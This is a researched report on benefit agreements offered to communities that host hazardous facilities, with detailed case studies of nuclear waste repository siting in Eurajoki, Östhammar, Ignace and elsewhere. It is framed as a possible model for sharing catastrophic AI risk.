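# Host community benefit agreements for hazardous facilities as a model for sharing AI risk

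## Why communities are paid to host hazardous facilities

A host community benefit agreement is a contract that gives money, services or rights to a community that accepts a hazardous facility, such as a nuclear waste repository, landfill, chemical plant or mine. The host community is the town, municipality or Indigenous nation on whose territory the facility stands, and the developer is the private company or state agency that builds it. The benefit package is everything the community receives under the agreement, in cash or in kind. Packages can be modest. Wes-Con, a firm that turned two abandoned missile silos in Idaho into disposal sites for hazardous materials, offered free waste disposal, additional fire protection and medical training, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Hazards* (1986).

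The agreements exist because a hazardous facility gives many people a small benefit but puts most of the risk on the few who live nearby. A nuclear waste repository, for example, benefits every household that uses nuclear electricity. In a 1981 policy statement, the association of US state governors explained local opposition by saying that the benefits go to the owner, to waste-producing industries and to the general public, "while the risks will be concentrated locally". The passage appears in the National Academies' *Hazardous Waste Facility Siting*.

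Hosting a hazardous facility can look like a bad deal to a town. In *Incentives and the Siting of Radioactive Waste Facilities*, Carnes, Copenhaver and colleagues (1982) listed five kinds of burden on a host: strain on local services, pollution from normal operation, damage from an accident, lost income from other uses of the land, and a mixed group including stigma and uncertainty. They observed that officials and industry concentrated on services and routine pollution, which governments know how to reimburse, while residents worried about the other three. A US repository would bring roughly 870 to 1,100 permanent jobs, but if the federal government owned it, it would not pay the taxes that a private factory pays. Most people accept that the waste has to go somewhere, but in a 1980 survey of three Wisconsin communities, nearly 70% of respondents thought a repository in Wisconsin should take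 only Wisconsin's waste, and just 5% would have accepted waste from anywhere in the country.

### How a payment can leave both sides better off

Suppose a repository is worth €20 to each of one million electricity users, and each of the 5,000 residents of the host town would accept it for €1,000. The users would gain €20 million in total and the residents would need €5 million, leaving a net benefit of €15 million. Without a payment, the town gets none of that benefit. Each resident would lose the equivalent of €1,000, far more than the €20 each user would gain, so residents are more likely to turn out for the public meeting to oppose the repository than users are to support it.

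If each user pays €10, the town receives €10 million, or €2,000 per resident. Each resident ends up €1,000 better off, and each user still gains €10. Any total payment above €5 million and below €20 million leaves both groups better off, and bargaining determines the amount within that range.

The calculation assumes that people know how large the harm will be, but often they don't. The National Academies chapter warned that many social and economic risks of a waste site emerge only during the siting process or over the long term, and that some are irreversible. If the harm in the example turned out to be worth €5,000 a resident, the true cost would be €25 million, and the agreement would have caused a net loss of €5 million even though everyone had signed it willingly.

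It also assumes that people know who bears the harm. The paid group is the people who receive benefits under an agreement, and the exposed group is the people who bear the risk. In the example, both groups are the same 5,000 residents. In practice, a waste lorry also exposes towns along its route to risk, and Carnes and colleagues conceded that leaving such places out was a serious gap in their analysis.

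A contributor to the National Academy of Engineering volume recommended replacing the word "compensation" with "benefit-sharing", because the public tends to see compensation as a bribe when health is at stake. An offer of money can even lower support by displacing people's civic motive for accepting a burden, an effect economists call crowding out. Where that happens, the offer itself changes the €1,000 figure in the example, so there is no fixed amount to discover.

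Finally, residents must be able to refuse. A figure of €1,000 measures the compensation residents need only if their refusal would stop the project. If the developer can build anyway, a town that accepts €200 a head has shown only that it prefers €200 to nothing. The strongest form of refusal is a veto, a community's legal right to stop a facility by withholding approval.

Even when towns can veto a facility, a poor town may accept a sum that a rich town would reject, so the cheapest willing host will tend to be a poor one. This is a central concern of environmental justice, the field and movement focused on how environmental burdens, and power over them, are distributed by race, income and place. Matching benefits to harms is only one idea of fairness. The National Academies chapter listed others, including putting burdens on those best able to bear them and sparing places that have already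 carried risks for the rest of society.

### Mitigation, compensation and incentive

Benefit packages mix three things that do different jobs.

- **Mitigation** covers measures that reduce a facility's harm or risk. Buying up the land around a site so that nobody lives on it is an example.
- **Compensation** is payment meant to make up for harm or risk that remains after mitigation. A guarantee that reimburses homeowners if the facility lowers the value of their houses belongs here.
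- **An incentive** is payment beyond compensation, offered to win acceptance. A 1975 Massachusetts law promised one dollar per ton to any community that agreed to host a regional plant for recovering resources from waste. The money rewarded consent and did not depend on any measured damage.

In the numerical example, suppose better barriers had lowered each resident's asking price from €1,400 to €1,000. The barriers are mitigation. Of the €2,000 payment, €1,000 is compensation and the remaining €1,000 is incentive.

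The town of Haverhill accepted the Massachusetts offer but withdrew after local opposition. North Andover then approved the plant almost unanimously at a town meeting and won the site in 1977.

Carnes and colleagues used "compensation" only for actual damage after an accident, and "reward" where this terminology uses "incentive". They also classed property guarantees as mitigation. The distinction still matters because developers often confuse the promise to leave a community no worse off with the promise to make it better off. *Community Benefits and Support Packages* (Richardson, Wylie and Haraldsen, 2009) describes a safeguard that potential hosts of radioactive waste generally receive, which is that the community should not end up worse off than before the process began. Mitigation and compensation can achieve this, but they give a town no reason to agree, and on the reasoning that Carnes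 and colleagues adopted, it will be indifferent. The incentive has to supply that reason, which is also why it attracts the charge of bribery. Carnes and colleagues answered that a reward becomes a bribe when the bargain treats either side unfairly, and they cited a contrast between an open trade of benefits for burdens and a secret deal with officials for personal gain.

### "Decide, announce, defend"

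For a long time most developers did not bargain with host communities. A ministry or company chose a site by its own criteria, then told the town and tried to rebut objections. Critics called this "decide, announce, defend". Kari, Kojo and Lehtonen (2021), who compared the Finnish and Swedish towns chosen for nuclear waste, wrote that the method failed in various countries during the 1980s and 1990s, mainly because local people rejected it.

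In 1994 Belgium's national waste agency, ONDRAF/NIRAS, drew up a long list of areas for a low-level waste repository and planned to shorten it by technical criteria. Publishing the list caused such turmoil in the places on it that the agency eventually gave up the approach, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Partnering for Long-term Management of Radioactive Waste* (2010). Hungary's search for a site for its power-plant waste failed in the same period because of vigorous public opposition. In Sweden, protests had already halted test drilling in 1985.

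*Alternatives to NIMBY gridlock*, a study of Canada and the United States, traces the protests to the order of events. ("NIMBY" stands for "not in my back yard".) Developers evaluated sites without consulting the public and without any wider plan for sharing the burden among regions. When the decision came out, residents felt unjustly singled out, and they organised. Money offered at that stage is hard to tell from hush money. Carnes and colleagues warned in 1982 that incentives would backfire if developers raised them before residents had assurances about safety and some control over the process.

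By the late 1990s, the United States had largely failed to open new disposal sites for hazardous and radioactive waste. A commentator in Public Utilities Fortnightly (1995) counted only one hazardous waste landfill, in Last Chance, Colorado, that had opened on a new site since Congress passed the main federal law in 1976. For low-level radioactive waste, the GAO, the auditing arm of the US Congress, found that states had spent almost $600 million on new disposal facilities by the end of 1998 without success.

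Some of these failures had causes other than high-handed developers. California licensed a site, but the federal government never transferred the land. A National Academies committee that examined one state's failed search put much of the blame on the law's timetable, which gave the siting commission 19 months to find and characterise a suitable site.

Asking for volunteers did not reliably work either. Peelle's *Voluntary vs. Directed Siting* describes how the small city of Martinsville, Illinois, volunteered to host a low-level radioactive waste site, but a special siting board rejected the site in 1992, after the state had spent $85 million. Volunteering did succeed for hazardous waste in the Canadian provinces of Alberta and Manitoba. In Wisconsin, landfill companies chose the site but had to negotiate terms with a local committee, with arbitration if talks failed. This process produced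 46 agreements from 1981 onwards, and only three cases went to arbitration. The towns had no veto, so ordinary landfills, at least, can sometimes be sited without one. It is doubtful that the same would hold for nuclear waste, which people fear far more.

### The partnership approach

Waste agencies responded by setting out to find a community willing to talk before settling the site and its design. In its 2010 survey of thirteen countries, the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, described this as a shift from "decide, announce and defend" to "engage, interact and co-operate". It identified four main components of what it called the partnership approach. Belgium, which began again in 1998, shows how these components work together.

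*Volunteering* means a local government expresses interest in having its territory studied, without committing to host anything. ONDRAF/NIRAS invited all 589 Belgian municipalities to volunteer. Four responded positively, all of which already had nuclear activity.

The agency uses "veto" to mean that a community may withdraw within a certain period, which is looser than a legal right to stop a facility. Belgian councils had only a "gentleman's agreement" with the waste agency, with no basis in law. The agreement still held when the council of Fleurus voted no, against the advice of its own local partnership, and the project there ended. Some countries let the national government override a local refusal, and French communities had no veto at all.

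*Joint work on the project* lets residents help design the facility. In the municipality of Dessel, local organisations and citizens sat in working groups with the agency's staff. They obtained a basement under the repository for monitoring and for catching any water that got in, and a fixed steel roof instead of a movable one.

The last element is a benefit package, which the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency justified as recognition that the host is volunteering an essential service to the nation. In Belgium, local partnerships helped draw up both the package and the facility's design, and the government chose Dessel as the host in 2006.

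Earlier evidence suggested that money alone would not be enough. In the Wisconsin survey, 77 people accepted a repository after interviewers offered them a growing list of benefits. Fewer than a quarter of them accepted for community payments alone. The others agreed only when offered access to information, independent monitoring, a seat on the governing board or the power to shut the facility down. The group was small and the question was hypothetical, but the answers fit the Belgian experience well.

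For the 2010 survey, national delegates to the agency's own forum reported on their countries' experience, most of which came from the early steps of siting, well before any repository had operated for decades. The survey is therefore good evidence that waste agencies had changed their methods, but weaker evidence that the resulting bargains last. Kari and colleagues add that the new approach did not simply replace the old one, and that hybrids of the two emerged. By 2021, the most advanced programmes were in Finland and Sweden, where the host municipalities approved repositories for spent nuclear fuel.

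### The question for AI

A hazardous facility puts the people near it at risk, while its benefits spread widely. Advanced AI reverses this pattern because its profits go mainly to a few firms and places, including the companies that develop it, while a catastrophe could reach everyone, even people who never used the technology. Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes harm on a national or global scale, up to human extinction. Extending the host community bargain from a town of 5,000 to a whole population raises questions about which parts of it would still work: who could refuse, who would pay whom, and what harm a payment could make up for.

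## Who is asked, and who can refuse

Finland and Sweden gave municipalities a veto over repositories for highly radioactive spent nuclear fuel. The council of Eurajoki, Finland, approved a repository in 2000, and the council of Östhammar, Sweden, approved one in 2020. Each town had dealt with the developer for more than a decade before it voted, and those years strongly influenced how free the vote was.

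### Finland: a search that began without asking

The Finnish search started with geology. TVO, a private company with two reactors at Olkiluoto in Eurajoki, screened almost the whole country between 1983 and 1985 and gave the authorities a list of 102 possible areas. Nearly all had survived a systematic process of elimination. Kari and colleagues recount that TVO added Olkiluoto after a separate review instead, because the power plant was already there. The authorities then cut the list to 85.

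In 1986 TVO announced its first investigation site, in the municipality of Ikaalinen. The Chernobyl accident happened the same year, and local resistance ended the work before it had properly begun. TVO had needed only the landowner's permission, so Ikaalinen had no legal power to stop it, but the company concluded that it needed local political support too. When it named five new sites in April 1987, including Eurajoki, it took each municipality's attitude into account but still did not ask for formal consent.

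Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 gave municipalities a veto. The government could not issue a decision-in-principle, the political ruling that lets a nuclear project proceed to licensing, unless the council of the proposed host gave a favourable statement. Parliament then ratified or rejected the government's decision. In *Compensation as Means for Local Acceptance*, a study of the negotiations in Eurajoki, Kojo (2008) judged that the Act left no doubt about the veto. But the veto applied only at the decision-in-principle stage. A company could investigate a municipality's bedrock for years without the municipality's formal agreement, so Kari and colleagues call the Finnish approach "semi-voluntary".

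### How Eurajoki changed its mind

Eurajoki's 1982 strategic plan opposed a repository, and in 1993 the council voted to keep a sentence forbidding one in its municipal report. The council voted again in December 1994 and removed the sentence.

Parliament had amended the law in between, in 1994, to ban the export and import of nuclear waste. IVO, a state-owned company with two reactors at Loviisa on the south coast, had been sending its spent fuel to the Soviet Union and later to Russia. Finland would now have to dispose of its own spent fuel, and the import ban eased the fear that a Finnish repository would take foreign waste.

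Tax also mattered. TVO supplied about a third of Eurajoki's tax revenue between 1984 and 1990, but a reform in the early 1990s replaced the tax TVO paid with a property tax, which upset the municipality's finances. A repository would also bring in property tax. According to Kojo, councillors came to believe that the developer might build it just across the municipal boundary, a few hundred metres from Olkiluoto. The neighbouring municipality would then have collected the tax, although Eurajoki would still have been close to the waste.

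TVO had its own reasons to want a settlement. Parliament had rejected a new reactor in September 1993, partly because the country had no solution for its spent fuel. In August 1995 TVO and Eurajoki signed a cooperation agreement. The company promised to take the municipality's interests into account, and the municipality promised to be objective, competent and prompt in deciding matters that affected the company. TVO and IVO also set up a joint company, Posiva, to manage their waste.

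Loviisa joined the search for a repository site because spent fuel from its nuclear plant could no longer be sent abroad. Detailed investigations began there in 1997, making it one of four candidates, along with Eurajoki and two municipalities without a nuclear plant. Eurajoki saw Loviisa as a rival, since only one town could collect tax from the repository. In 1999 Posiva reported that the main differences between the sites were in local attitudes. Residents of the two nuclear towns were less afraid of a repository and more willing to have one. Posiva chose Olkiluoto, which is in Eurajoki.

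From January 1998, representatives of Eurajoki, TVO and Posiva bargained in a working party, which held 21 meetings before the council's final vote and agreed, among other things, on a loan for a new old people's home. The council took the formal decisions, but the working party prepared them. Researchers obtained the working party's minutes only after the Supreme Administrative Court ruled in 2006, six years after the vote.

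On 24 January 2000, Eurajoki's council approved the repository by 20 votes to 7, on condition that it take only spent fuel produced in Finland. Posiva's application named only one site, so a refusal would have left the government with nothing to approve. This gave Eurajoki leverage, although Posiva could still have gone back to Loviisa.

The government granted a construction licence in 2015 and the world's first operating licence for a spent fuel repository in October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva had started drilling the holes for waste canisters in late August, as Nuclear News' *Posiva begins drilling disposal holes at Finland’s Onkalo repository* (2026) reports. Posiva may not start operating the facility until STUK, the Finnish nuclear safety regulator, has inspected it, and the company has given no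 start date. Disposal should continue until the 2120s, so a majority of 13 councillors in 2000 helped to commit Eurajoki for well over a century.

### Sweden: volunteers, then nuclear towns

The Swedish developer, SKB, is owned by the country's nuclear power companies. After protests stopped its test drilling in 1985, it gave geology less and less weight in deciding where to look first. By 1992 it had decided to start by studying municipalities that expressed an interest, regardless of their geology. At the end of that year it wrote to every municipality in Sweden to invite volunteers.

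Only a few remote municipalities came forward. SKB carried out studies in two northern ones, Storuman and Malå, where residents voted against further work in local referendums in 1995 and 1997 respectively. SKB accepted the results and left.

SKB had meanwhile turned to towns that already had nuclear facilities, and it wrote to the most promising ones in May 1995. It had already built the central store for spent fuel in Oskarshamn and a repository for short-lived waste in Östhammar, both without serious trouble. By 2000 it had carried out feasibility studies in eight municipalities, including the northern ones. Tierp, next door to Östhammar, narrowly refused to go further. Oskarshamn and Östhammar agreed to full site investigations, which started in 2002.

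Like Eurajoki and Loviisa, these two towns were competitors, but they bargained together. Both announced that they would reject the repository unless the losing town also received something. In 2009 they secured an agreement that would give the loser most of the money. Losing now cost a town much less, so each had less reason to accept poor terms just to beat the other.

SKB chose Östhammar in 2009. Its application went through public hearings in 2017 and 2018. The Land and Environment Court required more documentation, which SKB submitted in 2019. Östhammar's council approved the repository in October 2020. The government granted its permit on 27 January 2022, the court issued the environmental permit on 24 October 2024, and SKB began surface works in January 2025. At that point SKB still needed the radiation safety authority's approval to excavate the repository itself, and it expected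 to bury the first canisters in the late 2030s.

### How firm a veto is

Sweden's veto, unlike Finland's, can be overruled. The Environmental Code lets the government do this for a few kinds of facility, including nuclear waste repositories, when a project is exceptionally important to the nation. It may not do so if a more suitable site exists elsewhere, or if another municipality has a suitable site and would probably accept. Kojo noted doubts about whether the veto would survive a conflict between central and local government. Kari and colleagues report that a Swedish environment minister tried to settle these doubts by saying that the government would not consider overruling a municipality, and that a town would not lose its veto by letting SKB investigate.

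The assurance helped SKB get access to towns, but a later government could have dropped it without changing the law. The refusals in Storuman, Malå and Tierp do not show that the veto was secure from being overridden, because SKB had other places to go each time and the state had no reason to intervene. The override would have mattered if the last suitable town had refused, but Östhammar agreed.

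Finland's veto had no such exception, but parliament can rewrite the Act that grants it. In 2026 the Finnish parliament, the Eduskunta, passed a new Nuclear Energy Act (*Eduskunnan vastaus EV 110/2026 vp*, 2026). The government intended the law to take effect on 1 January 2027, according to World Nuclear News' *Finland looks to reform nuclear energy legislation*. In a statement published by the Eduskunta, opponents of the bill objected that a decision-in-principle would no longer require a statement from the host municipality or its neighbours. But a parliamentary committee's report, *Valiokunnan mietintö TaVM 21/2026 vp* (2026), describes the reform as securing municipalities' opportunities to participate and exert influence, a weaker assurance than a veto.

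The 2025 draft kept municipal approval as a condition of construction licences. Kuntaliitto (2025), the association of Finnish municipalities, supported this but wanted the same condition to apply to the decision-in-principle whenever the developer already had a site in mind. Eurajoki made a similar demand, and Loviisan kaupunki, the town government of its old rival, backed it.

Both early and late vetoes have drawbacks. Eurajoki's councillors voted in 2000, 15 years before the construction licence and 26 years before STUK completed its safety assessment for the operating licence. They had much less information than Östhammar's councillors, who voted after years of scrutiny by a court and a regulator. But refusing late is harder, because the developer has spent heavily by then and the government may already have declared that the project serves society as a whole. The Finnish towns' answer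 is to require approval at every stage, which is safest for a host but gives a developer more chances to lose its investment.

### "Involved" and "bystander" towns

A council can only use a veto well if it understands what it is voting on. Kari and colleagues compared how the two towns prepared, using mainly municipal reports and committee minutes. They call Östhammar an "involved partnership" because the town challenged the developer and the authorities and sometimes changed what they did. They call Eurajoki a "bystander partnership" because the town trusted the safety regulator and focused on the municipal economy.

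In 1995, Östhammar set up a group of seven representatives from the parties on its council, plus a secretary and four civil servants. The group commissioned a regional university to review SKB's work, and its questions led SKB to supplement its research. Before allowing site investigations, the town obtained a contract that gave it unlimited access to the results and required SKB to explain its progress to residents in terms they could understand.

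The organisation grew as the decision came closer. After 2009, one group of 11 members reviewed safety and another group of 11 reviewed environmental impact. A third group, with 27 members, continued the dialogue with the public and included people from neighbouring municipalities and from the Åland Islands, which belong to Finland. Between 2011 and 2013, the town ran courses for its representatives on subjects from thermodynamics to environmental ethics. It also collected about 300 comments from residents on a tour with 50 stops. In 2016, it added every council member to the dialogue group so that they would have followed the arguments before voting.

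Since the mid-1990s, Swedish law has let municipalities apply to the national Nuclear Waste Fund for money to review SKB's plans and inform their citizens. Finland had no equivalent arrangement. Loviisa asked for such funding in the late 1990s but did not get it, and the candidate towns were unwilling to pay for independent reviews themselves.

Eurajoki relied on committees in which its politicians and officials met the companies. The committees were useful for exchanging information but did not test Posiva's safety case. The environmental impact assessment, the main forum for public discussion in the late 1990s, left out safety, which was residents' greatest worry. In its 2013 statement on Posiva's application for a construction licence, Eurajoki relied entirely on STUK's expertise and added no conditions.

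A small municipality can sensibly leave safety to a regulator if the regulator is independent and competent. STUK's recent conduct offers some support for Eurajoki's trust. It began reviewing the operating licence application in May 2022. The ministry had asked for an opinion by the end of 2023 but extended the deadline in stages until June 2026. World Nuclear News reports that STUK published its assessment that August. A regulator that merely approved what the developer wanted would probably have finished sooner.

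But a town that relies on someone else's judgement has little to fall back on if that judgement is wrong. For that reason Östhammar's approach is the better model, even though it took 25 years and more public funding than most towns could expect. The evidence on Eurajoki is incomplete, though, because TVO did not give Kari and colleagues the minutes of its joint committee with Eurajoki from 2013 onwards. For that period they used the municipal board's minutes and an interview with a committee member. Eurajoki may have pressed the companies harder in private than the public record suggests.

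### Consent in a town that depends on the industry

Eurajoki would still have had nuclear waste if it had refused the repository. TVO already kept spent fuel in water pools at Olkiluoto, and supporters of the repository warned that the fuel might stay there, above ground, if the town turned the project down. They also feared that the repository and its tax revenue might go to another municipality. In 2010 TVO and Posiva paid about 90% of Eurajoki's property tax and provided almost a third of its total tax revenue.

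Without the repository, Eurajoki would still have had a nuclear hazard and possibly a budget shortfall, while a town with no nuclear industry would have had no nuclear hazard. Eurajoki would therefore accept less compensation than such a town even if the repository were equally dangerous in both places, so a low asking price in a nuclear town is poor evidence that the harm is small.

Kojo concluded that explanations of Finland's smooth siting process should give more weight to this dependence, to TVO's role, and to its partnership with leading local politicians. He argued that a few politicians did much to shift the municipality's position. In 1993 the local group of the National Coalition Party was already telling the council that disposal was a high-tech industry with no negative impacts.

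Dependence cannot be the whole explanation, though. Eurajoki also drew a third of its tax revenue from TVO in the 1980s, when it officially opposed a repository. The town refused for more than a decade, even though the money made refusal expensive. It changed its position only after the waste law and the tax system had changed and it risked losing the project to a neighbour.

Nuclear towns may also be willing because they are familiar with reactors, which is a better reason than dependence. Their residents have lived near reactors for years and often know people who work there, so they may judge the risks more accurately than strangers do. The Finnish record doesn't show whether familiarity or dependence made towns willing, because Eurajoki and Loviisa had both.

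Sweden offers a little evidence that municipalities accept for reasons other than tax revenue. Swedish municipalities do not collect property tax as Finnish ones do, so Östhammar had less tax revenue at stake and still accepted. But Östhammar also had a nuclear power plant that provided jobs. Storuman and Malå, two Swedish municipalities with no nuclear industry, voted no, and Belgium's four volunteers were all nuclear municipalities.

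Canada is the main counterexample. In 2024 the township of Ignace in Ontario, which has no nuclear plant, agreed to host a spent fuel repository, as did the nearby Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, subject to further regulatory steps. So a town without a nuclear industry can agree, but developers have little reason to expect it, given the European record.

### Nevada, England and the new US campuses

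The United States tried to site a nuclear waste repository without local consent. A 1982 law set up a comparison of several sites, but in 1987 Congress told the Department of Energy to study only Yucca Mountain in Nevada, a state with no nuclear power plants. Nevada's governor had a formal right to disapprove the site, but Congress could override the state's objection by a simple majority in each house, and did so in 2002. The 1987 law also offered Nevada annual payments under a benefits agreement if it gave up its right to disapprove, but the state never signed one.

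Nevada kept fighting the Yucca Mountain project in the courts and in Washington. In 2010 the Obama administration moved to abandon it, and Congress then stopped funding it. The site still holds no spent fuel. Nevada had no binding veto, but its opposition helped stop the project after the federal government had spent billions of dollars, so overriding the state did not save time.

Nevada refused the repository, but Nye County, where the mountain stands, later told the federal government that it consented. A similar split ended an earlier search for a site in England. In 2013 the boroughs of Copeland and Allerdale voted to continue talks about a repository, but Cumbria County Council, which covered both, voted to stop. A right to refuse therefore means little until the law settles which level of government holds it.

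The UK's current process, in place since 2018, lets local authorities withdraw at any time until a final test of public support, such as a referendum. An area that forms a partnership with the developer receives up to £1 million a year for local projects, rising to £2.5 million if deep drilling begins. These payments are hard to call a bribe, since the area receives them for taking part in talks, before it has committed to anything.

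Talks in Lincolnshire began over a former gas terminal at Theddlethorpe, on the coast. In January 2025 the developer, Nuclear Waste Services, shifted its focus to farmland further inland, and in June Lincolnshire County Council voted to withdraw, which ended the search in the area. The funding had not secured the council's agreement. But this refusal was fairly easy to respect, because deep drilling had not begun and the developer still had candidates in Cumbria. No one yet knows what would happen in Britain if the last remaining candidate wanted to leave.

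The latest American plan starts with governors. In January 2026 the Department of Energy invited states to express interest in hosting "nuclear lifecycle innovation campuses", which could combine fuel production, reprocessing and waste disposal. Five states signed non-binding agreements in July. Winning over the state first makes sense after Yucca Mountain, because a hostile state can delay a project for decades. But a governor represents millions of people who would share in the jobs and tax revenue, most of whom would live far from the site. The town that hosts a campus will start negotiating after its state has already welcomed the project, and the state's non-binding agreement cannot guarantee the town the right to refuse.

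## What the agreements pay, and when

Eurajoki, Oskarshamn, Östhammar and Ignace could each refuse a repository for spent nuclear fuel, and each was offered a benefit package before it had to give a final answer. The packages range from a loan for an old people's home to a payment schedule that runs until 2105. Their value to a town depends heavily on when the money arrives and what could stop it.

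### Eurajoki: a loan repaid with the lender's rent

The municipality of Eurajoki ran its old people's home in the Vuojoki mansion, which it owned. In April 1997 it had no plans to replace the home. By August, according to the minutes that Kojo studied, a new building had come up in talks with TVO, the reactor company, under the heading of nuclear waste management.

The joint working party took up the matter in 1998. TVO and Posiva at first replied that planning an old people's home was the municipality's job. That August the town's negotiators decided to demand both the cost of a new home and a moderate payment for the planning years from 2000 to 2010, when the town would receive no property tax from the repository.

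Under the resulting Vuojoki agreement, Posiva lent the municipality €6.39 million, plus a further €0.5 million, to build the new home. Posiva also leased the mansion, and the municipality used the rent to repay the loan. In effect, Posiva paid its rent years in advance. The companies had not thought the mansion useful as office space, so a large part of the rent was probably an incentive rather than payment for the space.

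Eurajoki's council approved the agreement on 3 May 1999, on condition that Posiva treat the municipality as the only site. Posiva signed on 26 May and applied to the government for permission the same day. The council voted on the repository itself in January 2000, eight months after it had these terms in writing. Kojo concludes that the municipality asked for the compensation in return for a favourable statement.

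### Filling a hole that the power company had made

Much of the remaining package had little to do with the repository. TVO had won an appeal against the 1993 property tax on its reactors. It then appealed against the 1994 tax, which left Eurajoki facing a refund of €1.19 million in March 2001. The working party looked for ways to return the money in another form.

| Item | Payer | Amount | What it was for | Timing |
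|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main loan for the old people's home | Posiva | €6.39 million | Benefit linked to the repository | Agreed before the council's vote |
| Addition to that loan | Posiva | €0.5 million | Offsetting the 1993 tax refund | Agreed before the vote |
| Loan to the ice stadium company | TVO | €0.5 million | Offsetting the 1993 tax refund | Agreed before the vote |
| Purchase of a water area from the municipality | TVO | €0.84 million | Offsetting the 1994 tax refund | Negotiated in the weeks before the vote |
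| Grants to a local business fund | TVO | €0.25 million over five years | Offsetting the 1994 tax refund | Negotiated in the weeks before the vote |
| Low-interest loan | TVO | €2.35 million | Easing the town's shortage of cash | Negotiated in the weeks before the vote |
| Property tax on the repository | Posiva | At most about €1.8 million a year | Ordinary tax | Due only if the repository went ahead |

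The municipality insisted on settling the €1.19 million before the council met on 24 January 2000 to vote on the repository, but let TVO choose how to pay it. The water purchase and the grants came to €1.09 million. TVO also agreed to pay for the schools' hours at the ice stadium, which may have covered some of the difference.

TVO would not connect any of this to the tax in writing, because a company could not compensate a municipality for taxes that the law had settled. The written record therefore showed only a water purchase and a skating sponsorship. TVO's managing director defended the appeals by arguing that the board and managers might have been held responsible for not appealing.

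The town may have roughly broken even in cash, but its position had weakened. A company must pay property tax whatever the council thinks of it, but it can choose whether to renew a grant to a business fund. TVO and Posiva did renew this grant, adding €150,000 for 2005 to 2009. Kojo observes that the appeals deepened Eurajoki's economic dependence on TVO.

The largest item over time was property tax, which the working party did not set. Posiva estimated in 1999 that its property tax would peak at about €1.8 million in 2021. Four years at that rate would exceed the whole Vuojoki loan. Even that peak would be less than the average of about €2.6 million a year in tax that TVO paid the municipality between 1984 and 1990, before any adjustment for inflation.

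By 2014, property tax made up 27% of Eurajoki's income, according to *How to Cope with Nuclear Power Plants and Final Disposal?* (Jalonen, 2014). Jalonen, the president of Eurajoki's council, added that the town of 6,000 was one of the richest of Finland's roughly 300 municipalities and had one of the lowest tax rates. The 27% includes tax on the reactors, so it reflects what Eurajoki gains from the nuclear industry as a whole and is little help in estimating what the repository contributes. Jalonen was also presenting the town's strategy as a success to an industry conference.

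### The safety argument that disappeared

In March 1999 Eurajoki's municipal manager told TVO and Posiva that the town would ask the state for a higher property tax on repositories. The town also wanted the state to leave this income out of the system that evens out tax revenue between municipalities. The companies objected that the requests could delay their application to the government and endangered the Vuojoki agreement.

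The municipality still sent the requests at the end of March. A draft had justified the higher tax by citing the increased safety risks of final disposal, but the municipality removed that argument after the companies commented on it.

Kojo calls the removal an important achievement for the industry, because a safety argument from the host municipality would have influenced the public debate. Eurajoki's negotiators may never have believed the argument and may have included it only to get a better tax rate. Kojo found that local supporters of the repository seemed to trust its safety and the Finnish authorities.

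Residents could not know that their representatives had written down a safety concern and withdrawn it while bargaining with the developer over a loan. Researchers learned of it only after the 2006 court ruling that opened the working party's minutes. Publishing a benefit agreement is therefore not enough if the bargaining record stays closed.

### Sweden: three times as much for the town that lost

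In *Continuing cooperation with two municipalities*, the developer SKB valued its 2009 agreement with the two towns competing to host the facility at about two billion Swedish kronor (SEK) in total "added value". About 75% (roughly SEK 1.5 billion) would go to Oskarshamn, which lost, and 25% (roughly SEK 0.5 billion) to Östhammar, which won.

To see how the split affects rivalry between the towns, suppose, for illustration, that the jobs and business from a repository are worth SEK 1 billion to a town after subtracting the burdens. If the whole SEK 2 billion went to the winner, it would gain SEK 3 billion and the loser would gain nothing, so each town would be tempted to ask fewer questions and accept weaker terms than the other. Under the 75/25 split, the winner gets SEK 1 billion from the repository and SEK 0.5 billion from the agreement, while the loser gets SEK 1.5 billion from the agreement.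 Each town is equally well off whether it wins or loses, so it can be demanding.

The split also weakens the charge that SKB bought Östhammar's consent, because Östhammar would have received three times as much from the agreement if SKB had not chosen it.

Although the agreement removed most of the reward for being chosen, it still gave both towns a reason to want a repository built somewhere. SKB planned to make most of the investments only after the government gave permission to build. A refusal that blocked the project would have put that money at risk for both towns, including Oskarshamn, which by then had no repository to approve.

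Oskarshamn already had the interim store for the country's spent fuel, and SKB planned to build a plant there to seal the fuel into canisters. Some of its 75% share can therefore fairly count as compensation for hazards it would have wherever the repository went. SKB's own explanation was that it had long-term operations in both towns and wanted good relations and a healthy local business community.

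The SEK 2 billion is also harder to value than a Finnish loan. It is SKB's estimate of what investments in infrastructure, education and business would be worth to the towns, so a municipality could not expect to receive SEK 0.5 billion in cash. SKB said that many investments directly connected with its operations would now go to these two places. Some might have happened anyway, perhaps elsewhere in Sweden, and SKB published no breakdown with the figure.

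SKB expected to make most of the investments between 2010 and 2025. The government did not grant its permit until January 2022, which left less than four years of that period for what was meant to be the larger part of the programme. SKB's figures date from 2009 and 2010, so they show what it promised but not what the towns have since received.

### Ignace: eighty years of payments

Canada's agreement with Ignace is public and far more exact. The developer is the Nuclear Waste Management Organization (NWMO), a non-profit that the country's nuclear electricity producers set up under federal law. Under the Township of Ignace's *Hosting Agreement*, signed in March 2024, NWMO is to pay C$169,962,100 in 2025 dollars, with adjustments for inflation.

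| Payment | Total, in 2025 dollars | When it falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Operating payments | C$86.8 million | Every year from 2025 to 2104, rising from C$0.5 million to C$1.2 million |
| Infrastructure and community well-being fund | C$30.0 million | Seven instalments between 2026 and 2038 |
| Milestone payments | C$27.5 million | At six steps, from the township's decision in 2024 to the end of waste disposal, around 2105 |
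| Support for the township's administration | C$11.7 million | From 2025 to 2102, mostly before the repository opens |
| Youth training | C$6.3 million | Every year from 2025 to 2094 |
| The township's part in studies and licensing | C$4.0 million | From 2025 to 2028 |
| Fee for each bundle of used fuel | At least C$3.7 million | From 2043 to 2104 |

On top of the scheduled payments, Ignace could ask for up to C$10 million for housing, infrastructure and emergency services. NWMO also promised to put a research and visitor centre in the township, and its *Triennial report 2023-25* (2026) gives 2028 as the expected opening date.

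The nominal total overstates the package's value because much of the money comes late. At an illustrative discount rate of 3% a year above inflation, the C$170 million is worth about C$90 million in 2025. About C$43.6 million is due before 2034, the scheduled year of the construction licence. These payments make up about a quarter of the nominal total but nearly half the value at the same discount rate. The last payment, C$6 million, is due in 2105, and the township receives nothing during the remaining decades of a 70-year monitoring period.

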